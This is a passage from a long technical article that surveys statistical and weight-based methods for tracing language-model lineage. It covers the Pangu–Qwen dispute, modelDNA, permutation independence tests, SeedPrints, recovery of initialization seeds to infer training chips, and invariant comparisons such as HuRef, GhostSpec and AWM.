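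Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known origin. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had curves virtually identical to those of its base, Llama 3.1 70B. Two reasoning models that outside developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its curves. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a 1.8-billion-weight model and whose curves remained very similar to its parent's. The researchers also compared MLP matrices and found that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were close there too, while two members of the Qwen family differed substantially.

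This is much better evidence than a cosine between normalization vectors, but the 0.927 is hard to interpret. A curve has only a few dozen points, and unrelated models can have similar trends from the first layer to the last. Sionic AI noticed, for example, that normalization vectors grow longer with depth in both Solar and GLM, so their lengths would follow similar curves even though their entries are uncorrelated. Shared trends like this probably explain why unrelated pairs score 0.3 to 0.7 on HonestAGI's measure instead of zero.

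It is also unclear which background distribution to use. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models with shared infrastructure and training methods. If similar methods alone can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is only slightly unusual for a developer who followed Alibaba's recipe closely. But if correlations that high require shared weights, which the highest-scoring Qwen pairs may have, 0.927 is much stronger evidence of copying. The twelve models form only 66 pairs, which is too few to settle the question, especially since each model appears in eleven of them.

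Yoon and colleagues also cited Pangu as evidence that the fingerprint is robust, because it survived Huawei's reported training on 13 trillion tokens. This argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen. To explain why Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, they guessed that Huawei had randomly reset the embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens) where the two vocabularies did not match. That is possible, but they did not test it. They nevertheless accused Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report. A similarity score could not support that charge even if it established descent.

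Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. According to The Decoder, the lab denied continuing the training of anyone else's model and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware. The Decoder also found that the deleted HonestAGI analysis was still readable in the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

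Bin Adil and Aamir's complaint that no neutral party could rerun the numbers seems a little strong. Huawei had released Pangu's weights on 30 June, Qwen's were public, and the calculation requires only one standard deviation per matrix. But rerunning it would only have confirmed the 0.927 figure, and the disagreement was over what that figure meant. Better evidence would have been a comparison with independent models of similar depth and training recipes, an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights wherever the matrix shapes allowed one, or early checkpoints like those Upstage later showed.

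### modelDNA's samples and signals

Bin Adil and Aamir cite the Pangu dispute as one reason for building modelDNA, which prints the scores of unrelated pairs of models next to every result. As of July 2026, the tool compares a suspect model with 37 reference models and takes about two minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on an ordinary internet connection.

To avoid downloading whole models, the tool reads only 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large matrix it samples. It chooses the blocks pseudorandomly, using a seed that depends on the matrix's role and layer, so it reads the same positions in two models of the same shape even if someone has renamed every tensor. The cosine between the samples estimates the cosine between the full matrices. The samples are also large enough for standard-deviation curves, since a standard deviation estimated from 524,288 values with a roughly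 bell-shaped distribution has a typical error of about 0.1%.

Aligned positions are useful only if the numbers are in the same order. Conversion to the GGUF format permutes rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type models, and modelDNA has to reverse this before it compares anything. The 0.998 for the four-bit Mistral copy came from such a file, after the tool had read 149 megabytes of its 4.4 gigabytes. (Aligned samples can also reveal the proportions in a merge.)

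The tool combines four kinds of evidence:

- standard-deviation curves for the attention and MLP matrices, following HonestAGI;
- normalization and bias vectors, compared directly;
- cosine similarity between the sampled entries of the large matrices;
- the 32 largest singular values of selected matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and do not change if someone reorders its rows or columns.

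Solar's case is a reason for caution about the second kind, because modelDNA compares these vectors by cosine. The effect on the final result should be limited, since the tool combines the vectors with the other signals and shows how unrelated models score on them.

A logistic model, a standard formula for turning several scores into one number between 0 and 1, combines the four signals. Bin Adil and Aamir do not let any signal have a negative weight, so greater similarity can never lower the result. If the tool can't compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs. This pulls the result toward "unrelated", which suits a tool meant to avoid false accusations, though Bin Adil and Aamir describe the substitution as neutral.

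A score of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one between 0.50 and 0.90 is labeled "same family, unresolved". If two candidates from one family both match and score within 0.03 of each other, the tool declares a tie. This can happen with a fine-tune of Mistral-7B, because versions 0.1 and 0.3 are closely related. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula to synthetic pairs and advise users to trust the rankings more than the exact scores, which are neither true probabilities nor p-values.

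### The LineageBench results

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 of the 15 models in LineageBench, their set of models with documented parents. They left out the other two because they expected the tool to be unable to resolve them. The tool compared each of the 13 with eight candidate parents and ranked the true one first every time. They also assembled 107 "hard negatives", each pairing a model with a wrong parent from another family or pairing two parents from different families. The lowest true pair scored 0.943 and the highest negative 0.660, so the AUROC was a perfect 1.0.

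Google's official instruction-tuned release, gemma-2b-it, had the lowest true score. The lowest score was 0.998 among community fine-tunes and 0.980 among models with continued pretraining. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest that the tool scores heavily tuned models conservatively. A somewhat more heavily tuned model could fall below the 0.90 threshold and into the unresolved band.

They also describe the band from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on this benchmark, but the highest-scoring unrelated pair, at 0.660, falls inside it. Under its rules, the tool would label that pair "same family, unresolved", so the label is not grounds for even a mild accusation.

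The hard negatives are also easier than their name suggests, because they exclude wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral-7B version 0.3 for a model built on version 0.1. Bin Adil and Aamir had good reason to exclude them. Such models share ancestry, so counting them as unrelated would penalise a correct detection. But many real disputes concern close relatives, and the AUROC of 1.0 does not measure how well the tool tells them apart.

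The two models they set aside gave the expected results. SOLAR-10.7B did not match because of its added layers. The other model was a copy quantized with GPTQ, which packs several four-bit weights into each stored integer. The tool does not unpack these integers, so it gave no result for the affected matrices, but its remaining signals still ranked the true parent first.

For two of the 13 scored models, the tool named the right parent but misjudged the relationship. It labelled AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from a chain of merges, "same family, unresolved". The tool flags a likely merge only when a model matches parents from different families, and all of AlphaMonarch's ancestors are Mistral fine-tunes. It also labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy. The two models differ in number format and have a cosine similarity above 0.999, and the tool treats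 any such pair as differing only in format.

The four-bit Mistral copy had a lower cosine similarity, 0.998, although nobody had trained it further. Quantization can move the weights more than a light fine-tune does, so modelDNA may label a heavily quantized copy a fine-tune, with a note that it could be either. An examiner has to look at the weight difference itself to tell them apart. Rounding errors are bounded by the spacing of the quantized values and look much like noise, while fine-tuning leaves a more structured change, such as the low-rank difference that LoRA produces.

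## Testing whether two models share a random starting point

In both the Solar and the Pangu disputes, people argued over which unrelated models to use as a background for the similarity score. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid that choice by building the background from one of the two disputed models. They shuffle the order of its neurons many times, compare each shuffled copy with the other model, and count how often a copy matches it better than the original does. If the original order matches far better than the shuffled ones, the two models almost certainly started from the same initialization.

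### The null hypothesis

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the complete weights of the two models. The null hypothesis, which is the claim the examiner tries to reject, is

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂,

where ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent. Only the initialization counts as random. Zhu and colleagues treat everything else, including the training text, its order and any random choices during training, as part of a fixed procedure A that turns starting weights θ⁰ into trained weights θ = A(θ⁰). If two developers draw their starting weights separately, the trained weights are independent too, whatever procedures the developers use.

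Sharing training data or learning from another model's outputs therefore doesn't violate the null hypothesis, but fine-tuning another model's weights does.

Rejecting it doesn't show who copied from whom, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Shuffled copies and an exact p-value

Most current language models use a gated MLP, which computes

f(x) = Σᵢ dᵢ · σ(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x).

The sum runs over the hidden units (neurons). Unit i has a gate row gᵢ, an up-projection row uᵢ and a down-projection column dᵢ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A 7-billion-weight Llama model has 11,008 of these units in each of its 32 layers. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping all three vectors of unit 5 with those of unit 900 leaves the output unchanged.

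Turning this into a test requires two assumptions. The first is that the starting numbers are equally likely to come in any order, which holds for standard initialization because the program draws every unit's numbers in the same way. The second is that shuffling the units and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling. Common optimizers such as SGD and Adam satisfy this because they update a unit based on its gradients, not its position. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, breaks the strict version of the second assumption, but Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover it, and developers of language models now rarely use dropout.

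Under these assumptions, a shuffled copy of model A is a model that A's developer was exactly as likely to have ended up with as A itself. If B has nothing to do with A, there is no reason for A's actual order to fit B better than a shuffled order does, so A is equally likely to rank anywhere among its copies. With the T copies as the background distribution, the usual add-one formula for the p-value becomes

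p = (1 + number of copies more similar to B than A is) / (T + 1),

with a random draw to settle ties. If an examiner makes 99 copies and none of them beats the original, p takes its smallest possible value, 1/100 = 0.01. This p-value is exact, meaning that unrelated models produce a value of 0.01 or less 1% of the time.

The guarantee on the rate of false matches depends only on how A's developer trained A, so a company can test other developers' models against its own without trusting those developers. Tampering with B can hide a real relationship, but it can't raise the rate of false matches.

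The proof holds for any measure of similarity. Zhu and colleagues tried the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights, which earlier researchers had dismissed because some related pairs of models were farther apart than unrelated ones. It worked well in the shuffling test, probably because raw distance depends heavily on the size of a model's weights, and shuffling doesn't change that size.

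### A faster test, layer by layer

Making thousands of shuffled copies of a large model is slow. Zhu and colleagues get much smaller p-values from a calculation that needs no copies:

1. Take the up-projection matrix from the same layer of both models, so that each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of A and every row of B.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
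4. Check whether the pairing follows the original order, with A's row 1 matched to B's row 1, row 2 to row 2, and so on.

The check uses the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. If π(i) is the row of B that the pairing assigns to row i of A, and h is the number of rows, then

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

A fine-tune keeps most units in place, so r is close to 1. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely, so r follows a known distribution around zero that does not depend on the models chosen. The quantity t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) then follows a standard t-distribution, which gives the p-value. With h = 11,008 units, even a correlation of 0.05 gives t ≈ 5.25 and a p-value below one in ten million.

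The procedure also works on activations. The examiner feeds both models the same random tokens, records how strongly each hidden unit responds, and matches the units by their responses instead of their weights.

Fisher's method combines the p-values from L layers into one:

X = −2 Σ ln pₗ.

If the models are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If two layers each give p = 0.01, then X = −2(ln 0.01 + ln 0.01) = 18.42, and for four degrees of freedom the combined p-value is e^(−X/2)(1 + X/2) = 0.0001 × 10.21, or about 0.001. This is larger than the product of the two p-values, 0.0001, because many other pairs, such as 0.001 and 0.1, have an equally small product.

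Combining p-values this way can turn weak evidence from many layers into strong evidence. If each of the 32 layers of a Llama model gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million. This calculation is valid only if the layers' p-values are independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, using the fact that the units in one layer can be shuffled without affecting the order in any other.

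### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues collected 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and documented histories, which make 210 pairs. In 69 pairs the two models come from the same family tree, and in the other 141 they do not. The tests detected all 69. These are some of the p-values for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with | Known relation | Distance, 99 copies | Up-projection weights | Activations |
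|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | derivative | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | derivative | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | derivative | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The smallest values are at the limit of what ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent. In practice they rule out only coincidence, because the chance of a mislabelled file or a bug is far greater than one in 10³⁰⁷.

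Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest of these cases. It descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama and had 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as much as Llama 2's pretraining. Even so, enough units had stayed in place for the test to reach the same limit as it did for a lightly tuned chatbot. Comparing outputs would have misled the examiner, because Code Llama's next-token probabilities differ more from Llama 2's than Llama 1's or Amber's do, although only Code Llama is related to Llama 2.

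The tests also work on larger models. Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, had a p-value at the same numerical limit when tested against Llama 2 70B. The p-values against Llama 2 70B were 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin-70B. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The test shows only that the two models share a starting point, but Llama 2 was already public when Miqu leaked, so it isn't a serious possibility that Llama 2 derives from Miqu.

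These tests fail if an uploader shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works as well as before, but the tests compare units by position, so the p-value is no longer low. A high p-value is therefore evidence against ordinary fine-tuning but almost no evidence against deliberate concealment. The tests also require both models to have the same architecture.

### A version that tolerates reordering

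Reordering the units of a gated MLP preserves its output only if each unit's gate row and up-projection row move together. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues uses this constraint. It matches the two models' units by gate activations, matches them again by up-projection activations, and then correlates the two matchings with each other instead of with the original order.

For example, suppose a copier rearranges a layer's four units from 1, 2, 3, 4 into the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The original unit 1 is now in position 2, unit 2 in position 4, unit 3 in position 1 and unit 4 in position 3, so a perfect matching is (2, 4, 1, 3). Its Spearman correlation with (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1 − 60/60 = 0, so the faster test does not detect the copying. But the gate and up-projection activations both give the matching (2, 4, 1, 3), so the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

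This test no longer gives an exact p-value. When two models are independent, each matching is random on its own, but the two matchings may still be related. If units with a certain kind of gate tended to have a certain kind of up-projection in every trained model, both matchings could pair the same units, and the correlation would rise even without a shared starting point.

In practice this does not seem to happen much. Across the 141 independent pairs, the robust test's values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would, while every related pair was at the numerical limit. This is good evidence that independent pairs score 0.05 or lower about 5% of the time, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether values as small as 10⁻¹⁰ are as rare as they should be.

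Zhu and colleagues also tried to trigger a false alarm by training two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same public dataset, Dolma, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. They tested the pair after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The up-projection test gave values between 0.641 and 0.819. The robust test gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027, in that order.

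They count this as no false positives, which is fair given how tiny the p-values are for related models. An examiner using a threshold of 0.05 would still have flagged the last checkpoint. One p-value that low among 16 (four tests at four checkpoints) is not surprising. But the robust test's p-values also fell at every checkpoint, and 18 billion tokens is a very short run for a model of this size. A longer run would show whether the decline was chance.

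To simulate someone determined to hide that they had copied a model, the researchers replaced one MLP at a time in Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a new MLP of double the width. They trained each replacement from random weights for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old MLP's outputs. The robust test still detected the relationship with Llama 2 in all 32 replaced layers.

This is impressive, but it makes a positive result harder to interpret. The replacement layers started from fresh initializations and learned only from the outputs of the originals, which amounts to distilling a single layer. Under the formal definition, a model distilled from a fresh initialization is independent of its teacher. The robust test evidently responds to layers that do the same job in the same way, whether or not anyone copied their weights. Ordinary distillation probably would not trigger the test,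 because it uses the teacher's final outputs and constrains the inner layers much less, but this experiment does not establish that.

The same technique extends the test to models without gated MLPs, such as GPT-2. The examiner trains a gated MLP to imitate the ordinary one in each model, then compares the two imitations. The test gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, and 0.359 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, the p-value was 10⁻⁶³. DistilGPT2's developers probably built it from some of GPT-2's layers.

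### Locating reused layers

The robust test works on one layer at a time and does not need equal widths, so it can show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 MLPs with each of the smaller model's 28 and counted a pair as matched if its value was below 0.0001. If the values behave like p-values, chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches among the 896 pairs. The researchers used the matches to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 Meta had kept, and did the same for the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2.

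Pairing the hidden units also showed which ones survived when Meta pruned each MLP from 14,336 units to 8,192. In the first layer, the survivors were spread across the whole original range, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192.

Partial copying can show up too. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different design from Mistral-7B but took some of its layers. Testing its weight matrices separately gave small p-values for the embeddings and some of the attention matrices. For a model like this, "related to Mistral" is too vague a finding, and the examiner should name the matrices. (Other measures also tolerate rearranged weights, usually without p-values.)

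### Preferences that come from the seed

Even before training, a language model predicts some tokens far more often than others. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an untrained Llama-style model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token it rated most likely to come next. About 20% of the vocabulary accounted for the top prediction on 80% of the inputs. Another seed produced a different set of frequently predicted tokens, while the same seed produced a stable set even on other types of graphics processor.

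Training changes these preferences enormously but does not quite erase them. Tong and colleagues compared a model's preferences before and during training and found that the average rank correlation levelled off at about 0.006 instead of falling to the level of chance. They do not fully explain why. One plausible reason is that training corrects a model's predictions on real text but does little to directly change its responses to gibberish, so some of the original pattern remains.

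Their test, also called SeedPrints, measures what is left:

1. Generate many sequences of random input vectors and run both models on them. Made-up vectors avoid the risk that a model has seen part of an input in training.
2. For each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores. These tend to be more stable than the favourites, because training mostly pushes down tokens that are wrong.
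3. Keep the outputs on both lists, and convert each model's scores on them to relative probabilities.
4. For each such output, compute Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the two models rank the random inputs in the same order.
5. Test whether these correlations are higher than correlations between tables of pure random numbers.

The researchers trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order each time. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as a match. Every trained model matched its own untrained starting point. When the test used the models' internal states instead of token scores, the p-values ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. No trained model matched another seed's starting point, though one comparison had a p-value of 0.035.

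This p-value has a weaker basis than the one from shuffled copies because its background consists of random numbers instead of real unrelated models. Unrelated models could share preferences if they were trained on similar text, although the four-seed experiment suggests that they don't, at least at this scale.

A further experiment bears directly on the Pangu dispute. Tong and colleagues took a base model with seed 1000 and continued training it on The Stack, a collection of computer code. They gave the same extra training to a model with seed 123, then compared both with the base. SeedPrints separated them easily, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁸ for the true descendant and above 0.4 for the other model. Four older similarity measures did worse:

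| Measure | True descendant | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation curves | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| Similarity of activations (REEF) | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| Cosine over all weights | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Cosine over products of weights | 0.123 | 0.026 |

Tong and colleagues count all four as failures because the true descendant scored below 0.8, a fixed threshold borrowed from earlier work. That threshold is a little too strict for the two cosine measures, which ranked the true descendant well above the unrelated model. An examiner with a proper background distribution might have got the right answer. The 0.301 for unrelated weights is probably another effect of normalization vectors, which make up a noticeable part of a small model's total.

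The standard-deviation curves, which HonestAGI used against Huawei, barely separated the two models after training on code. After training on simple children's stories, the unrelated model scored 0.950, higher than the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, so similar training alone can produce a correlation that high. This weakens the accusation considerably but does not clear Pangu, because the test used small models of identical design and each curve had only 12 points.

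On full-size public models, SeedPrints has less of an advantage. In a benchmark of 58 models from six families, its AUROC was 0.992, against 0.995 for the standard-deviation curves and 0.994 for the cosine over products of weights. It also grows weaker with further training. In comparisons with Llama 2 7B, its p-value was 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but 0.002 for Code Llama, which was fine-tuned on 500 billion. The up-projection test gave Code Llama a p-value so small that it reached the numerical limit, so an examiner with full weights and matching architectures should generally start with that test.

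The name "SeedPrints" is also somewhat misleading, because the strongest matches reflect more than a shared seed. Comparing a model with its own untrained starting point gave p-values around 0.001 on token scores, while comparing the base model with its code-trained descendant gave p-values that were effectively zero. Most of the difference must come from the base model's training, which the descendant inherited along with the seed.

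### Recovering the starting numbers

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which describes an attempt to recover a model's initialization outright. The main purpose of the work was to find out which chips Chinese developers were using, but the method also yields the seed, which helps trace lineage.

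A random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed and settings. A graphics processor splits the job among many parallel workers, called threads, each of which fills positions at regular intervals. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that a large initialization uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. That comes to 270,336 threads on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, which have 132 cores; 303,104 on the newer Blackwell B200 and B300, which have 148; and 311,296 on the GB200 and GB300, which have 152.

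The thread count determines where each number goes. In a simplified version, position 300,000 on a B200 gets the first number from thread 300,000. On a Hopper chip, the threads have already started their second round, so the same position gets the second number from thread 29,664. The two chips produce the same numbers for the first 270,336 positions and different numbers after that.

Training changes most of these starting values but doesn't erase them completely. Weights for tokens that never occur in the training text can keep their starting values almost exactly, and the other weights stay faintly correlated with theirs. The researchers generate the starting values for each candidate combination of seed and thread count, compare them with the published weights, and keep the combination that fits best. According to Owen, they then test that combination, without further adjustment, on weights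 they had left out of the search.

A faint correlation is enough to detect a shared starting point because models have so many weights. A correlation of 0.005 would be indistinguishable from chance across a thousand weights, but across 100 million it is 50 standard deviations from zero.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough that some unrelated numbers will appear to match. Unemployment Labs estimates that the strongest chance match would reach about 8 sigma, which seems slightly cautious because the largest of 6 trillion independent draws from a bell curve would be a little over 7. For each of the six models flagged as Blackwell, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the study reached 20. Chance is not a credible explanation for these matches, so any serious error would have to be in the method or in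 what the researchers infer from a match.

The method's results also agreed with the hardware developers had publicly disclosed in all 24 cases where they had done so. One was NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the 152-core layout and whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. With only 24 cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 12%. The researchers also reproduced the match on actual Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which adds some confidence.

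### What the chip reading does not show

The six models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also matched Hopper, so the method does not label every recent Chinese model as Blackwell.

A match identifies the kind of chip that generated the starting weights, but developers can train on a different machine. Unemployment Labs still reasonably takes the match as support for Blackwell training, and its estimates of cluster size, roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for each model, depend on that assumption. A Hopper match can't distinguish the H800 from the H100 SXM or the H200, even though export rules have treated these chips differently.

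Owen explains that AMD's MI300X can also produce this layout when configured to use 148 or 152 of its cores, which the researchers confirmed. To distinguish AMD from NVIDIA, they checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the two companies' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same check was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs does not rule out AMD for those models but considers it very unlikely, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

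The weights also contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, notes that the chips may have been in a data centre outside China, as is common for Chinese companies, and that anyone involved may not have broken export law. Сизов also reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios cited intelligence sources earlier in the year when he accused Moonshot of using banned chips. The fingerprint makes the hardware part of that accusation more credible, but contracts and shipping records are needed to determine whether Moonshot's access was legal.

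### Shared seeds as evidence of lineage

A recovered seed can help settle a dispute over copying. If a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch and discloses the seed, software and layout, an examiner can regenerate the starting values and look for their traces in the disputed matrices, which takes far less work than searching for an unknown seed. A clear match would be strong evidence for the developer's claim, and a clear match to the alleged parent's seed would be strong evidence against it. Failure to find any seed is weak evidence either way, because long training may have obscured the traces.

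The examiner has to check each matrix separately because one checkpoint can contain several initializations. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, is built on Hopper-era weights but has a small part whose initialization matches the B200 or B300. Someone evidently added a new component to an older model, so testing only that component would give the wrong history for the rest.

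A shared seed is also weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Programmers often reuse seeds such as 42 out of habit, and two teams with the same seed, software, layer sizes and chip layout could start with identical weights without either having taken anything from the other. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status.

Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro start from the same seed, and suggested that K3.1-Pro may be a K3 checkpoint with further post-training. The names and the four months between the releases make this the most natural reading. But Moonshot could also have started a second full training run from the same seed, in which case K3.1-Pro would not descend from K3's trained weights. Comparing the two models' weights should distinguish these possibilities, since a second full run would normally end up much farther from K3 than post-training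 would.

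## Comparing models whose weights have been rearranged, pruned or reshaped

Llama 2 7B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. Researchers pruned and then retrained it to make Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, which uses 2,048 numbers per token and has 24 layers. The two models' matrices have different shapes, so an examiner can't compare them entry by entry. Reordering the 4,096 positions consistently throughout a model, or reordering its hidden units, also prevents an entry-by-entry comparison from working, even though the outputs and matrix shapes stay the same.

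Researchers have compared models with rearranged weights in three ways: by comparing quantities that do not depend on the order of the weights, by putting both models' weights in the same order first, and by comparing the models' internal activations instead of their weights.

### Products of weight matrices

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, start from the observation that the direction of a model's weight vector barely moves once pretraining has converged. Reordering does change that direction, so they use products of matrices in which the reordering cancels out. One of them is

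M = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,

where the rows of X are the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens, and W_Q and W_K are a layer's query and key matrices. If P is a matrix that reorders the positions, X becomes XP and W_Q becomes PᵀW_Q. Their product is XPPᵀW_Q, which equals XW_Q because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The same cancellation happens on the key side. M has one row and one column for each token, so its size does not depend on the model's width.

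HuRef works well on ordinary fine-tunes but not on models with very long further training. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 60 related pairs and 90 independent ones. With the threshold high enough to exclude every independent pair, HuRef detected all ten fine-tunes but only five of the ten models with continued pretraining. It missed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had one trillion.

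The independent pairs averaged 3.6% similarity among 7-billion-weight models and 2.2% among 13-billion-weight models, with a maximum of 12%. Even a sample of 90 pairs may not include an outlier. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports a HuRef score of 0.38 for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, a pair it classes as independent. Its other 26 independent pairs all scored within 0.1 of zero.

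### Singular values of attention products

Singular values, the stretching strengths that modelDNA also compares, survive rearrangement too. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [3, 0; 0, 1]
R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]
RA = [1.8, −0.8; 2.4, 0.6]

A stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. R is an orthogonal rotation of about 53 degrees. The rotated matrix RA looks quite different from A, and the cosine similarity of their entries is only 0.6. But singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and

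(RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA = [9, 0; 0, 1],

because RᵀR is the identity. The singular values of RA are therefore still 3 and 1.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes GhostSpec, a method that uses the singular values of two matrix products in each attention layer, W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O (value and output). It uses products because opposite changes to the two matrices can cancel out, leaving their product the same. On a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat changed in this way, the singular values of the separate matrices gave a similarity of 0.26, while those of the products gave 0.976.

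The comparison has four steps:

1. Keep the largest singular values of each product and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the mean squared difference between every layer of one model and every layer of the other.
3. Match the layers in order, allowing the deeper model to skip some at a small penalty.
4. Average the differences over the matched layers and convert the result to a similarity score.

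The conversion formula gives a perfect match 0.976 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues used 55 pairs built around Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Compared with | Relation | GhostSpec score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | continued pretraining | 0.953 |
| Llama 2, 70% pruned and retrained | Llama 2 7B | pruning | 0.965 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2 7B | pruning to a smaller shape | 0.889 |
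| Camelidae-8x7B | Llama 2 7B | expansion into experts | 0.976 |
| Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B | Mistral-7B | expansion | 0.976 |
| OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B | independent | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | independent | 0.000 |

A threshold of 0.85 gave an F1 score of 0.987 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. The researchers had chosen that threshold to suit the same 55 pairs, so they applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs of models with about 3 or 32 billion weights, and it classified all 12 correctly. A simpler version of GhostSpec, which compares only the trend across layers, also got all 12 right, but one independent pair scored 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

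In GhostSpec's tests, Pangu Pro MoE was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tune of it, and had negligible similarity to Yi-1.5-9B and Llama 2 13B. This adds to HonestAGI's evidence in the Pangu dispute because GhostSpec's rescaling removes the overall size of the singular values, which is mostly what HonestAGI's standard deviations measure. But similar training may also produce similar singular values. Chen and colleagues found closely matching curves for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes from one series. Wang and colleagues sensibly describe a connection between Pangu and Qwen as possible and ask for further evidence.

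### Matching positions before comparing

AWM takes the second approach and works out the reordering first. It uses the embedding matrix, in which each row belongs to a token and each column to one of the model's internal positions. The examiner keeps only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, then computes the cosine similarity between every column of one model and every column of the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of solving assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It ignores minus signs at this stage, since a position's sign can be flipped throughout a model without affecting the outputs. (The robust independence test matches hidden units in much the same way.)

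The examiner applies this pairing, with any sign flips, to the query and key matrices. To compare the aligned matrices, AWM uses a version of centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y are two matrices with m matching rows, then

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)),
HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)².

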